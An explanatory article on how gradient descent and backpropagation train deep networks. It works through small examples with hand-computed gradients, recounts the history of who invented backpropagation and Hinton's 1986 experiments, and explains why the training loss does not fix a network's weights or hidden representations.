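# Gradient descent and backpropagation: how deep networks are trained, and what training does and does not determine about the result

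## Networks, losses and gradients

Gradient descent is a method for making a quantity smaller by repeatedly and slightly adjusting the numbers it depends on. In deep learning, the quantity is a neural network's average error on a set of examples, and the numbers are the network's weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions in a large language model. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes which direction to adjust each weight. Almost every deep network in use today was trained with some version of this procedure.

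The training procedure can be written in one line of algebra, but its result is much harder to characterise. Very different weights can give the same low error, and it is not obvious from the algebra which of them training will reach.

### The multilayer perceptron

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. The simplest deep network is the multilayer perceptron, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) builds up from single units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The usual nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

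A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs. Put the weights of each unit in one row of a matrix W and the biases in a vector b. Starting from the input h₀ = x, layer k then computes

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, hₖ = ReLU(zₖ),

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. The last layer usually skips the nonlinearity, so its z is the network's output f(x). The layers before it are the hidden layers. A network that takes the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit, passes them through 100 hidden units and ends in 10 outputs, one per digit, has 79,510 adjustable numbers. The symbol θ stands for all of them in one long list, and "weights" usually covers the biases too.

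The nonlinearity matters because a product of matrices is another matrix, so without ReLU a hundred layers can compute only what a single layer could. Theorists still study these deep linear networks. Their output is linear in the input but not in the weights, which multiply one another. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count them among the most useful solvable models because they keep many behaviours of real networks and often allow exact answers.

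The norm of a list of weights, ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The same formula applied to the entries of a matrix gives its Frobenius norm. A matrix maps the sphere of all inputs of length 1 to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The singular values of the matrix are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 has rank 2, but for most purposes it behaves like a matrix of rank 1.

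### The loss, and the data it leaves out

Training needs a list of m examples, each an input xᵢ with its target yᵢ, and a function ℓ that scores how far an output is from its target. The loss is the average score:

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For numerical targets, ℓ is often half the squared difference between the output and the target. For classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The examples stay fixed during training, so the loss depends only on the weights.

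The aim of training is generalisation, which means low error on examples that were not used in training. Petersen and Zech assume that old and new examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution, and they define the risk as the expected loss on a new draw. If the risk is far above the training loss, the network has overfitted. The true distribution is unknown, so researchers estimate the risk by averaging over a finite test set held out from training, as *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) does. A good test result alone therefore supports conclusions only about inputs from the same distribution.

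Classical statistics bounds the gap between the risk and the training loss. These bounds depend on how rich the set of available functions is relative to the number of examples, and for a fixed architecture that richness grows roughly with the number of weights. Deep networks often have more weights than examples, and Petersen and Zech note that the classical bounds are then void. Many such networks still generalise well. Part of the explanation must be which low-loss network training finds, so the details of training are worth studying.

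### The gradient and the update rule

The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list with one entry per weight: the slope of the loss as that weight changes and all the others stay put. Its use comes from a first-order expansion. For a small change v in the weights,

L(θ + v) = L(θ) + v · ∇L(θ) + an error of order ‖v‖².

The middle term is the best linear prediction of how the loss will change. Among all changes of a given small length, the one with the largest predicted drop points exactly opposite to the gradient, which gives the update rule of gradient descent:

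θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Substituting the update into the expansion gives a predicted change in the loss of −η‖∇L‖², with an error of order η². So wherever the gradient is not zero, a small enough step lowers the loss.

That guarantee is purely local, and a global one requires an assumption about the shape of the loss. The simplest case in Petersen and Zech is a loss whose upward curvature lies between two positive constants, μ and M, in every direction and at every point. Such a loss has exactly one minimum, and with step size 1/M each update multiplies the bound on the squared distance to that minimum by 1 − μ/M. Gradient descent therefore converges to the same minimum from any starting point, and the route affects only how long this takes. The loss of a deep network does not have this shape, so the result of training can depend on the route.

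Computing the exact gradient for a single update requires a pass over every training example, and there may be millions. In practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. Other optimisers, such as Adam, also rescale the update separately for each weight.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step:

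θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ),

with λ a small positive constant. For SGD this is the same thing as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, show in two lines of algebra. The equivalence fails for Adam, according to *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with everything else. With SGD, then, a preference for small weights that comes from weight decay belongs to the objective. It is no hidden effect of the path.

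Proofs are often easier if gradient descent's discrete steps are replaced with gradient flow, the smooth motion dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that gradient descent approaches this flow as the step size goes to zero. How well the flow approximates gradient descent at ordinary step sizes is partly an empirical question. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), experiments on simple networks that classify handwritten digits found that reducing the step size changed the training results only slightly, even though the starting step size was many orders of magnitude larger than the accompanying theorem allowed. Hofmann (2026), however, argues in *The Map Behind the Flow* that several characteristic effects of deep learning come from the finite steps themselves, and that gradient flow captures them poorly. These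 findings can both be correct for different networks and step sizes.

### A network with two weights

All of this already happens in a network small enough to work out by hand. It has one input, one hidden unit with no nonlinearity, one output and no biases:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x.

Train it on a single example, input 1 and target 1, with half the squared difference as the score. The loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²,

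and its two partial derivatives, which together make up the gradient, are

∂L/∂w₁ = (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and ∂L/∂w₂ = (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁.

Each slope is the current error, w₁w₂ − 1, times the *other* weight, so how fast one weight moves depends on the size of the other.

With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the output is 0.5, the loss is 0.125, and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.25). A step with η = 0.1 moves the weights to 0.55 and 1.025. The linear prediction for the new loss is 0.09375, slightly too low, since the true value is about 0.0952. With η = 4 the linear prediction is useless, because the weights move to 2.5 and 2, the output becomes 5, and the loss rises to 8.

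Gradient flow on this network conserves the difference w₁² − w₂². The rate of change of each squared weight is twice the weight times the weight's own rate of change, and for both weights this equals −2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁w₂. From the starting point above, the difference stays at −0.75, so the only zero-loss point the flow can reach is roughly w₁ = 0.83, w₂ = 1.20. If the flow starts from w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5, which gives the same loss and the same output, it ends at roughly w₁ = 1.20, w₂ = 0.83.

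Finite steps conserve w₁² − w₂² only approximately. Hofmann shows that each update multiplies it by 1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)², so the step with η = 0.1 changes it from −0.75 to about −0.748. For gradient flow in a wider version of this network, with many hidden units whose contributions are summed, *Position* (2025) gives a formula for every weight at every moment of training, which is possible for few networks.

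### Weights, function and representation

The two endpoints of the flow, (0.83, 1.20) and (1.20, 0.83), are different lists of weights, but both networks compute the same function, returning their input unchanged. The hidden unit's activity also differs, at 0.83x in one network and 1.20x in the other. Two trained networks can therefore be "the same" in at least three senses, in their weights, in the function they compute or in their hidden activity, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these senses.

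The first level is the weights, the list θ itself. Gradient descent operates on this list and on nothing else.

The second is the learned function, the map from inputs to outputs. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "realisation map" for the rule that takes a list of weights to the function it computes. That map is many-to-one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged; a single layer of 100 units allows about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Whether two functions match also depends on the inputs compared, since two networks may give equal outputs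 on every training example and different ones elsewhere.

The third level is the representation, the pattern of hidden-unit activity that each input produces. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as a table for a chosen layer, with one row per input and one column per unit. To compare two such tables, researchers must decide which differences to ignore. Almost everyone ignores the order of the columns, because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. Many also ignore rotations of the whole table, and some ignore any invertible linear transformation. A claim that two networks have "the same representation" therefore means little unless researchers specify the similarity measure they used.

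Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden representations, as the two endpoints showed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) demonstrates this in linear networks with one hidden layer, using a random walk through the weights that changes the hidden activity but not the output. Networks can also have the same hidden activity and compute different functions, as the two-weight networks (1, 1) and (1, 3) do when they return x and 3x. If a ReLU unit is off for every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing either the hidden activity or the output.

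### What fixes the result

A training recipe is everything that goes into producing a network. Simon and colleagues divide it into the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule, and they count the starting weights and settings such as step size as part of the learning rule. The person running the experiment knows all of these ingredients and can record every weight, activity and gradient during training. Simon and colleagues see the difficulty as one of complexity, because the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

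The central question is which properties of the trained network follow from the loss, which from the path that gradient descent takes, and which from the rest of the training setup. This question has a full answer for the two-weight network. Zero loss forces w₁w₂ = 1, so the loss and this very restrictive architecture together determine the function, but not the weights or the hidden activity. Under gradient flow, those depend on the starting point through the conserved difference w₁² − w₂². Under gradient descent, they depend on both the starting point and the step size.

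Small changes to the training setup change what the loss and the training path each determine. Simon and colleagues note that with extremely weak weight decay and unlimited training time, training first minimises the loss and then minimises the norm among the weights that achieve that minimum. In this example, the weights drift slowly from (0.83, 1.20) to (1, 1), so the path no longer determines their size. If the network also has a bias at its output, so that it computes w₂w₁x + b, the loss no longer determines even the function, because the same single example allows any function with w₁w₂ + b = 1.

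## How backpropagation computes the gradient

Each of the two slopes in the two-weight network took one line of algebra, but a large network needs billions of slopes for each update. Backpropagation computes them all together, exactly apart from rounding, using a few times the computation needed to run the network once. It starts from the error at the output and works backward layer by layer, reusing at each layer the results it has already computed for later layers.

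### The forward and backward passes

The loss is an average over training examples, so its gradient is the average of the individual examples' gradients. We can therefore consider one example (x, y) at a time.

The forward pass runs the network from layer 1 to layer n, computing each layer's total inputs zₖ and then its activities hₖ = φ(zₖ), where φ is ReLU or another nonlinear function. It ends with the output zₙ and its score ℓ. All the z's and h's stay in memory because the backward pass uses them.

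The backward pass computes a number δ for each unit, the slope of the score with respect to that unit's total input z. At the output, if the score is half the squared difference between zₙ and y, then δₙ is the error, zₙ − y. For cross-entropy, with the usual softmax function turning outputs into probabilities, δₙ is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class.

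Hidden units have no targets, so their δ has to come from somewhere else. A hidden unit i affects the score only through the next layer. If its activity rises by a small amount ε, the total input of unit j in the next layer rises by ε times the weight from i to j, and the score changes by δⱼ times that. Adding up these changes over all j gives the slope with respect to the activity of unit i. Multiplying by φ′(z), the slope of the nonlinearity, turns this into the slope with respect to its total input. For a whole layer at once,

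δₖ = (Wₖ₊₁ᵀδₖ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(zₖ).

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The transpose ᵀ swaps the matrix's rows and columns, so the weight that carried activity from i to j in the forward pass carries δ from j back to i.

The slopes of the weights follow directly. The weight from i to j enters j's total input multiplied by the activity of i, so its slope is δⱼhᵢ. In matrix form,

∂ℓ/∂Wₖ = δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ, ∂ℓ/∂bₖ = δₖ.

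For a single example, this gradient matrix has rank at most 1, because every row is a multiple of the same list of activities. A batch of 32 examples gives a gradient of rank at most 32, however large the layer is.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) set out the calculation in this two-pass form in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They used "back-propagation" for the entire training procedure, including the weight changes, but in stricter modern usage it refers only to computing the gradient. The letter δ comes from the "delta rule", an older method for networks without hidden units, which changes each weight in proportion to the output error times the input. Their longer book chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, presents the method as a generalisation of that rule.

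### A worked example

An example network has two inputs, two ReLU hidden units, one output and no biases. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, −1), the second has (0.5, 0.5), and the output unit has weights (1, 2). The only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 2, and the loss is half the squared error.

In the forward pass, the total inputs of the hidden units are 1 − 2 = −1 and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. ReLU turns these into activities of 0 and 1.5. The output is 1 · 0 + 2 · 1.5 = 3, so the error is 1 and the loss is 0.5.

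In the backward pass, δ at the output is 3 − 2 = 1. Multiplying it by the hidden activities gives the gradient for the output weights, (0, 1.5). Multiplying it instead by the output weights gives (1, 2), and multiplying that elementwise by the ReLU slopes, 0 for the first hidden unit and 1 for the second, gives the hidden units' δ values, (0, 2). The gradient for each hidden unit's incoming weights is its δ times the inputs, (1, 2), which gives (0, 0) for the first unit and 2 · (1, 2) = (2, 4) for the second.

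With η = 0.01, the second unit's incoming weights become 0.48 and 0.46, its outgoing weight becomes 1.985, and the other three weights do not change. The new output is 1.985 × 1.4 = 2.779, and the loss is about 0.303. The squared length of the gradient is 1.5² + 2² + 4² = 22.25, so the linear approximation predicts a drop of 0.01 × 22.25 = 0.2225 and a lower loss of 0.2775.

Most of this gap of 0.026 comes from squaring the error. If the output fell by 0.2225, as the gradient predicts, the error would be 0.7775, and half its square is already 0.302. The remaining 0.001 arises because both layers change at once. Each slope is correct only if all the other weights stay fixed, but here the outgoing weight fell by 0.015 while the activity it multiplies fell by 0.1. The linear prediction of the output omits the product of these two changes, 0.0015. Deeper networks have many more such products.

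The first hidden unit was off, so this example changes none of its three weights, although they can still affect the output. Raising the first weight from 1 to 2.5 would switch the unit on and increase the output from 3 to 3.5. The gradient doesn't show this because it describes only the effect of very small changes. The unit can also be on for a different example. On the input (2, 1), its total input is +1, so its weights receive a gradient again.

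Some units are off for every training example, and practitioners call them dead. In the first hidden layer such a unit stays dead under plain gradient descent, because its inputs never change, and its weights remain wherever they were when it switched off. In later layers, changes further down can revive it. (At exactly z = 0 ReLU has no slope, and software usually takes it to be 0.)

The formulas also show why training has to start from unequal weights. Two hidden units that start with the same incoming and outgoing weights have the same activity and the same δ on every example, so they receive the same updates and remain identical. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) gave this as the reason for starting with small random weights. The starting weights therefore affect the result before any data arrive, because they determine which units can become different.

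### What the gradient costs

The obvious alternative to backpropagation is the method of finite differences, which is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see how much the loss has changed. In the worked example, where one weight has a slope of 4, adding 0.001 to that weight raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.504008, which gives an estimated slope of 4.008. The method is slightly inaccurate, and for N weights it needs N + 1 runs of the network.

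One forward pass through the digit classifier, which has 79,510 adjustable numbers, takes 79,400 multiplications. Finite differences would take about 6.3 billion multiplications to compute the gradient for a single image. Backpropagation takes about 160,000, including the forward pass.

In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication. The backward pass adds one to carry δ back through the weight and another to compute the weight's own slope, so the two passes together take about three times as many multiplications as the forward pass alone. The digit classifier takes only about twice as many because nearly all its weights are in the first layer, where δ does not need to be carried back to the pixels. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives the same factor of three for calculations made up of additions and multiplications, counting only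 the multiplications. He also quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 called the factor of N + 1 a common misconception and put the usual ratio at 1.5. The figure depends on what one counts, but it does not grow with the number of weights.

Forward-mode differentiation is another exact method. As the computer runs the network, it also tracks how fast every z and h changes when one chosen weight changes. This gives the exact slope for that weight, but every other weight needs its own run. Backpropagation is an instance of reverse-mode differentiation, which starts from one final number and finds its slope with respect to everything that went into it. Training has one final number, the loss, and an enormous number of weights, so reverse mode takes much less computation.

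Backpropagation reduces computation through the order in which it multiplies a chain of matrices. It works backward from the loss, so each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes a million multiplications when the hidden layers have 1,000 units. Starting at the input and tracking 1,000 directions at once would mean multiplying a matrix by a matrix at each step, which takes a billion.

The slope of the output with respect to an input is also a sum over all the paths that connect them, and each path contributes the product of the slopes along it. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, there are 10²⁰ paths from a given input to a given output. Backpropagation doesn't need to list them, because the δ of each unit is already the sum over all paths from that unit to the loss.

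Backpropagation loses this efficiency when we need the slopes of many outputs separately, a limit Griewank describes as the lack of a cheap Jacobian principle (a Jacobian is the table of slopes of several outputs with respect to several inputs). A language model that scores 50,000 possible next words needs one backward pass for the slopes of its loss, but in general 50,000 passes for the slopes of every score. Griewank also notes that multiplying the loss's matrix of second derivatives by a vector takes roughly as much computation as a gradient. Researchers can therefore estimate the largest curvature of a big network's loss without writing out that matrix, which would have N² entries.

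The main drawback of the reverse order is the memory it requires. A network in ordinary use can discard a layer's activity once it has computed the next layer, but training has to keep every layer's activity until the backward pass returns to it. According to Griewank, the simplest scheme needs memory in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass. The standard remedy, checkpointing, saves memory but takes more time. For example, a program training a network of 100 layers might store the activity of every tenth layer and recompute the ones in between when it needs them. It then holds the activity of about 20 layers in memory at a time, but has to do roughly one extra forward pass.

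### Vanishing and exploding gradients

As backpropagation moves back through the layers, it repeatedly multiplies δ by a weight matrix and by the slopes of the nonlinearity. Over fifty layers, shortening δ by a tenth at each layer leaves about half a percent of its original length, while lengthening it by a tenth at each layer makes it about 117 times as long. The early layers of a deep network therefore get a gradient of useful size only if the factor per layer stays very close to 1.

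The networks of 1986 made this difficult because their units used the logistic function, which maps any total input to an output o between 0 and 1. Its slope is o(1 − o), which is never more than 0.25 and is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. A chain of ten such units joined by weights of 1 shrinks δ by a factor of at least a million. In their book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues noted that the slope fades at the extremes but considered this an advantage, because units already close to fully on or off would change little, which they believed helped keep learning stable.

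An active ReLU unit has slope 1, so the change in δ's length at each step back depends on the size of the weights and the number of active units. Suppose each layer has d units and the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. About half the units are then active, and each step back multiplies the squared length of δ, on average, by d/2 times the variance of the weights. A variance of 2/d keeps that length steady on average. This holds only at the start, since training changes the weights.

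Another remedy is to change the architecture. In a residual network each layer adds its result to its input, hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + g(hₖ₋₁), so the slope with respect to hₖ₋₁ is the slope with respect to hₖ plus a contribution through g. Even if that contribution is tiny, the slope with respect to hₖ is passed back in full. akmaier's essay *Five Months in Munich* reports that Sepp Hochreiter, then a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich, analysed vanishing gradients in his June 1991 thesis and proposed connections of weight 1.0 to prevent them.

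Backpropagation computes vanishing gradients correctly. The slopes really are that small, and finite differences with perfect arithmetic would give the same values. Vanishing gradients still affect the result of training, because under plain gradient descent a weight with a tiny slope hardly changes. The early layers can then stay close to their random starting weights, while most of the fit to the data comes from changes to the later layers. An optimiser that rescales the update for each weight, such as Adam, can weaken this effect.

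### Does the algorithm affect what is learned?

Replacing backpropagation with another method that returns the same gradient would produce the same trained network, provided the architecture, data, starting weights, batch order and optimiser stayed the same. The update rule uses only the gradient from backpropagation, so the first update would not change. The second gradient would then be the same too, and so on through to the final weights. The network would therefore compute the same function and have the same hidden activity. This counts against the common claim that backpropagation itself discovers features or pushes networks towards one kind of solution.

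Forward-mode differentiation would pass this test, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Symbolic differentiation, which writes out the derivative as a formula, would also pass. Laue (2019) argues in *On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation* that symbolic differentiation and reverse mode perform the same operations, although textbooks often contrast them.

In practice, computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the difference may grow over a long training run. This also happens between two implementations of backpropagation, so it isn't evidence that the algorithm itself favors particular outcomes. Methods that only approximate the gradient are different, because the approximation itself can change where training ends up.

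What shapes the network during training is therefore the gradient, rather than the method used to compute it. With any method, a unit that is off for an example receives no gradient from it, and each weight's slope is calculated with the other weights held fixed, even though they are about to change too. The requirement that units be differentiable also comes from using gradients. In their book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues rule out the threshold units of earlier networks, which jump from off to on, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite.

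Backpropagation makes it practical to compute the gradient for large networks. With a hundred billion weights, a single update by finite differences would take a hundred billion runs of the network, so nobody would train such a network this way. Even with backpropagation, deep networks were hard to train until hardware improved. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, recalls that before 2010 many researchers thought networks with many layers needed a preliminary stage of training without labels. His group then set a record on a standard set of handwritten digits with plain backpropagation. They used the same gradient formula as Rumelhart and his co-authors, but graphics processors let them run many more training steps.

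### Who invented it

The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century. The efficient way of applying it to long calculations appeared in several fields before it became famous in machine learning. Griewank lists chemical engineering, circuit design and weather forecasting among those fields, and says he rediscovered the method himself in 1987.

The Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa described reverse mode in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to know how rounding errors add up in a long calculation. A small error at an intermediate step changes the final result by that error times the slope of the result with respect to the step, so he needed these slopes, which reverse mode computes. He published some of the results in English in 1976. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa did not promote his approach as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it drew little response until the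 late 1980s.

Schmidhuber traces a precursor of backpropagation to the control theorist Henry Kelley in 1960. He credits Shun'ichi Amari with proposing in 1967 to train multilayer perceptrons by stochastic gradient descent. He credits Paul Werbos with first proposing backpropagation for neural networks in 1982, building on his 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart arrived at the method independently in the early 1980s. In the 1986 publications that made it popular, Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams mention similar work by David Parker and Yann Le Cun but not the earlier inventors.

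Schmidhuber has argued for years that researchers who republished the method in the 1980s failed to cite the prior work, even in later surveys. He acknowledges that his history can look like a conflict of interest because his own team features so prominently in it. The dispute intensified when Honda awarded Hinton a prize and, in Schmidhuber's reading, credited him with inventing backpropagation. In a reply reported in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented it. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three authors had not known the history when they first published. Hinton does claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations.

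The two men disagree less about the facts than the tone suggests. Schmidhuber accepts that the experiments of Rumelhart and his co-authors demonstrated useful representations in hidden layers, but he maintains that Amari's networks had learned such representations about two decades earlier. On the evidence, Linnainmaa has the best claim to having invented the general algorithm, and Werbos to having first applied it to neural networks. The 1986 work led other researchers to use it.

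### The experiments of 1986

That work mattered because of what the hidden units did. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether a row of six binary inputs reads the same in both directions. No single input gives any information about whether the row does, so a network without hidden units cannot solve the problem. They used two hidden units and trained the network on all 64 possible inputs 1,425 times.

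The solution is easy to read from the weights. Within each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the contributions of a symmetric input cancel and both hidden units stay off. The sizes on each side of the middle are roughly 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of about 1:2:4, which ensures that no asymmetric input cancels to zero. The two hidden units' weights have opposite signs, so any asymmetric input switches one unit on, and that unit suppresses the output.

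Nobody programmed the network to use this scheme, and the task does not require this exact ratio, since 1:3:9 would prevent accidental cancellation just as well.

The better-known experiment was about family relationships, and Hinton's paper describes it most fully. He drew up two family trees with the same structure, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Together the trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt …", using twelve relationships such as father, aunt and nephew. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to name the second person or people. Hinton trained it on 100 of the facts and kept four for testing.

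Each person had their own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English, young or related to anyone. The 24 person units fed into only six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another six. A middle layer of 12 units combined the two groups and fed into six more units, which fed into 24 output units, one per person. The starting weights were random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and training ran through the facts 1,500 times.

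Hinton then looked at the weights from the 24 people to the six hidden units. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the corresponding position.

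None of the six units representing the first person encoded that person's sex. Hinton explains that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, and the sex of the first person adds no further information. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. This suggests that the units came to encode what helped reduce the error on these questions, and not a distinction that people would consider basic.

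The formula δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ helps explain how this can happen. When the input is Colin, only Colin's unit is on, so his six weights change in proportion to the δ's that come back from the hidden units. Over a whole pass, they change in proportion to the sum of the δ's for all the facts about Colin. The codes for people whose facts produce similar δ's tend to become more similar, even though their inputs have nothing in common.

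The codes helped the network answer questions about facts it had not seen in training. Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights, and it got all four test facts right in one run and three in the other. Guessing among 24 people would rarely do so well. The network also could not have relied on simple associations between inputs and outputs, because the first person in each test question had never appeared in training with the correct answer.

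Still, eight test answers, in a domain whose regularities Hinton had built in, and an interpretation by eye of a few hidden units are weak evidence for any general claim. He presented the result only as a demonstration that at least one network could do the task, and said he knew of no theory of how a set of examples should be generalised.

The weights Hinton examined were shaped by weight decay as well as by the error on the facts. He shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the result easier to interpret. Without this decay, the network reached negligible error after 573 passes rather than training for the full 1,500. He observed that the decay sometimes led two units to develop nearly the same weights, each half as large as one unit would need. The squares of two weights of w/2 add up to w²/2, compared with w² for a single weight of w, so splitting a feature between two units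 lowers the penalty without changing their combined contribution. The training objective therefore did not always favour having one unit per concept.

Rumelhart and his co-authors also addressed the most common objection of the time, that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. They reported that this very rarely happened and that they had seen it only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections created paths around these minima.

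Extra connections also leave more room for solutions that nobody had in mind, and Hinton had nearly abandoned backpropagation over one of them. He later recalled an early test in which a network had to pass eight different signals through three hidden units. He expected it to use the eight on/off patterns that three units can form. The network reached zero error with a different solution, but Hinton inspected the weights before he checked the error, and when they lacked the structure he expected, he concluded that backpropagation was not much good.

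## What the training loss leaves undetermined

Hinton's three-unit network had reached zero error with a solution he did not expect, and he could not have told from the error alone which solution it was. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training inputs, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs on those inputs. The loss is therefore equal at all these settings and cannot determine which one training reaches. If training regularly ends at one kind of solution, some other part of the training procedure must be the reason.

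The first premise is true by definition, as long as the loss contains no penalty on the weights. The second depends on the network and the data, and comparing the number of equations with the number of weights gives a rough idea of when it holds. Fitting 1,000 images exactly, with ten outputs each, imposes 10,000 equations on the digit classifier's 79,510 weights. If any solution exists, one would normally expect the solutions to form a surface of about 69,500 dimensions. With 60,000 images, there are more equations than weights and the comparison guarantees nothing, but the network's symmetries still give many settings of the weights identical outputs.

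In the two-weight network, the weights that give zero loss form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. It runs through (0.01, 100), (0.83, 1.20), (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), and has a mirror image where both weights are negative. The gradient is zero everywhere on the curve, so gradient descent stops at whichever point it reaches. All these points give the same function, so the loss determines the function but not the individual weights.

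The training loss also leaves the function undetermined if some inputs never vary in training. Suppose a second input feeds the same hidden unit through a weight w₃, so that f(x₁, x₂) = w₂(w₁x₁ + w₃x₂), and the only training example is (1, 0) with target 1. The weight w₃ has no effect on the loss, so the curve of zero-loss weights becomes a surface. Two networks with w₁ = w₂ = 1 both have zero training loss, but on the new input (1, 1), the one with w₃ = 1 returns 2 and the one with w₃ = 5 returns 6.

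### Different weights, same function

Besides swapping and rescaling ReLU units, Braun and colleagues use two changes that leave the network's output the same on every input. One adds a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The other duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. More training data cannot remove this freedom, because the data constrain only outputs.

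Different weights can compute the same function. This makes no difference to someone who just runs the network, but it matters when comparing or combining weights. For example, two weights applied in sequence return their input unchanged whether they are set to (0.5, 2) or (2, 0.5), but the average of these settings, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies the input by about 1.56. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) therefore proposes converting ReLU layers to a standard form before comparing them, by rescaling each unit's weights to a fixed length and matching units by the inputs that activate them.

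### Different representations, same function

Braun and colleagues worked out every pair of weight matrices W₁ and W₂ that minimises the squared error of a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Their result holds for any training data, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

In one of their examples, a network learns 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each item enters as a random list of 16 numbers and passes through 16 hidden units to 31 outputs. The outputs encode the item's place in the hierarchy, such as that a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights for which the table of each hidden unit's activity for each item is a picture of an elephant, while the network's outputs are still correct for every item.

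A two-layer linear network can produce the same outputs with different hidden activity. Let the columns of the matrices X, Y and H hold the inputs, the targets and any desired hidden activity. The random inputs are linearly independent, so X has an inverse, and W₁ = HX⁻¹ produces exactly the activity H. If H also has an inverse, W₂ = YH⁻¹ turns that activity into the right outputs. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁ = YX⁻¹, which does not contain H.

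Braun and colleagues describe the representation by its similarity matrix, which lists the dot product between the hidden activities of every pair of items and is unaffected by rotations. In the elephant network, this matrix is unrelated to the hierarchy. They call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine the matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which weights the network happens to have. They then divide the solutions into four classes, which the three-weight network above can illustrate.

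| Solutions | What they minimise, besides training error | In the three-weight network | Do the data determine the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | w₁w₂ = 1, any w₃ | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | w₁w₂ = 1, w₃ = 0 | no |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², hidden activity plus output weights | w₁ = w₂ = ±1, any w₃ | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | w₁ = w₂ = ±1, w₃ = 0 | yes |

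The general solutions include all the others, and every minimum-weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution. A minimum-representation-norm solution need not be a least-squares solution, because minimising the representation norm doesn't constrain the weights from input directions absent from the training data. The two task-specific classes generally have different similarity matrices. In the hierarchy example, minimising the representation norm gives a similarity matrix that follows the hierarchy, while minimising the weight norm gives one that mixes the hierarchy with the chance similarities between the random inputs.

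In these networks, good performance on new data does not require a task-specific representation. Minimising the error on a second dataset, among the solutions for the first, constrains only the product W₂W₁, so the hidden activity on the training items does not indicate the test error. Robustness to input noise does not require a task-specific representation either. Noise of variance σ² raises the expected loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², which also depends only on the product. Minimising this loss therefore selects the least-squares solutions, which still include ones whose hidden representations are not specific to the task.

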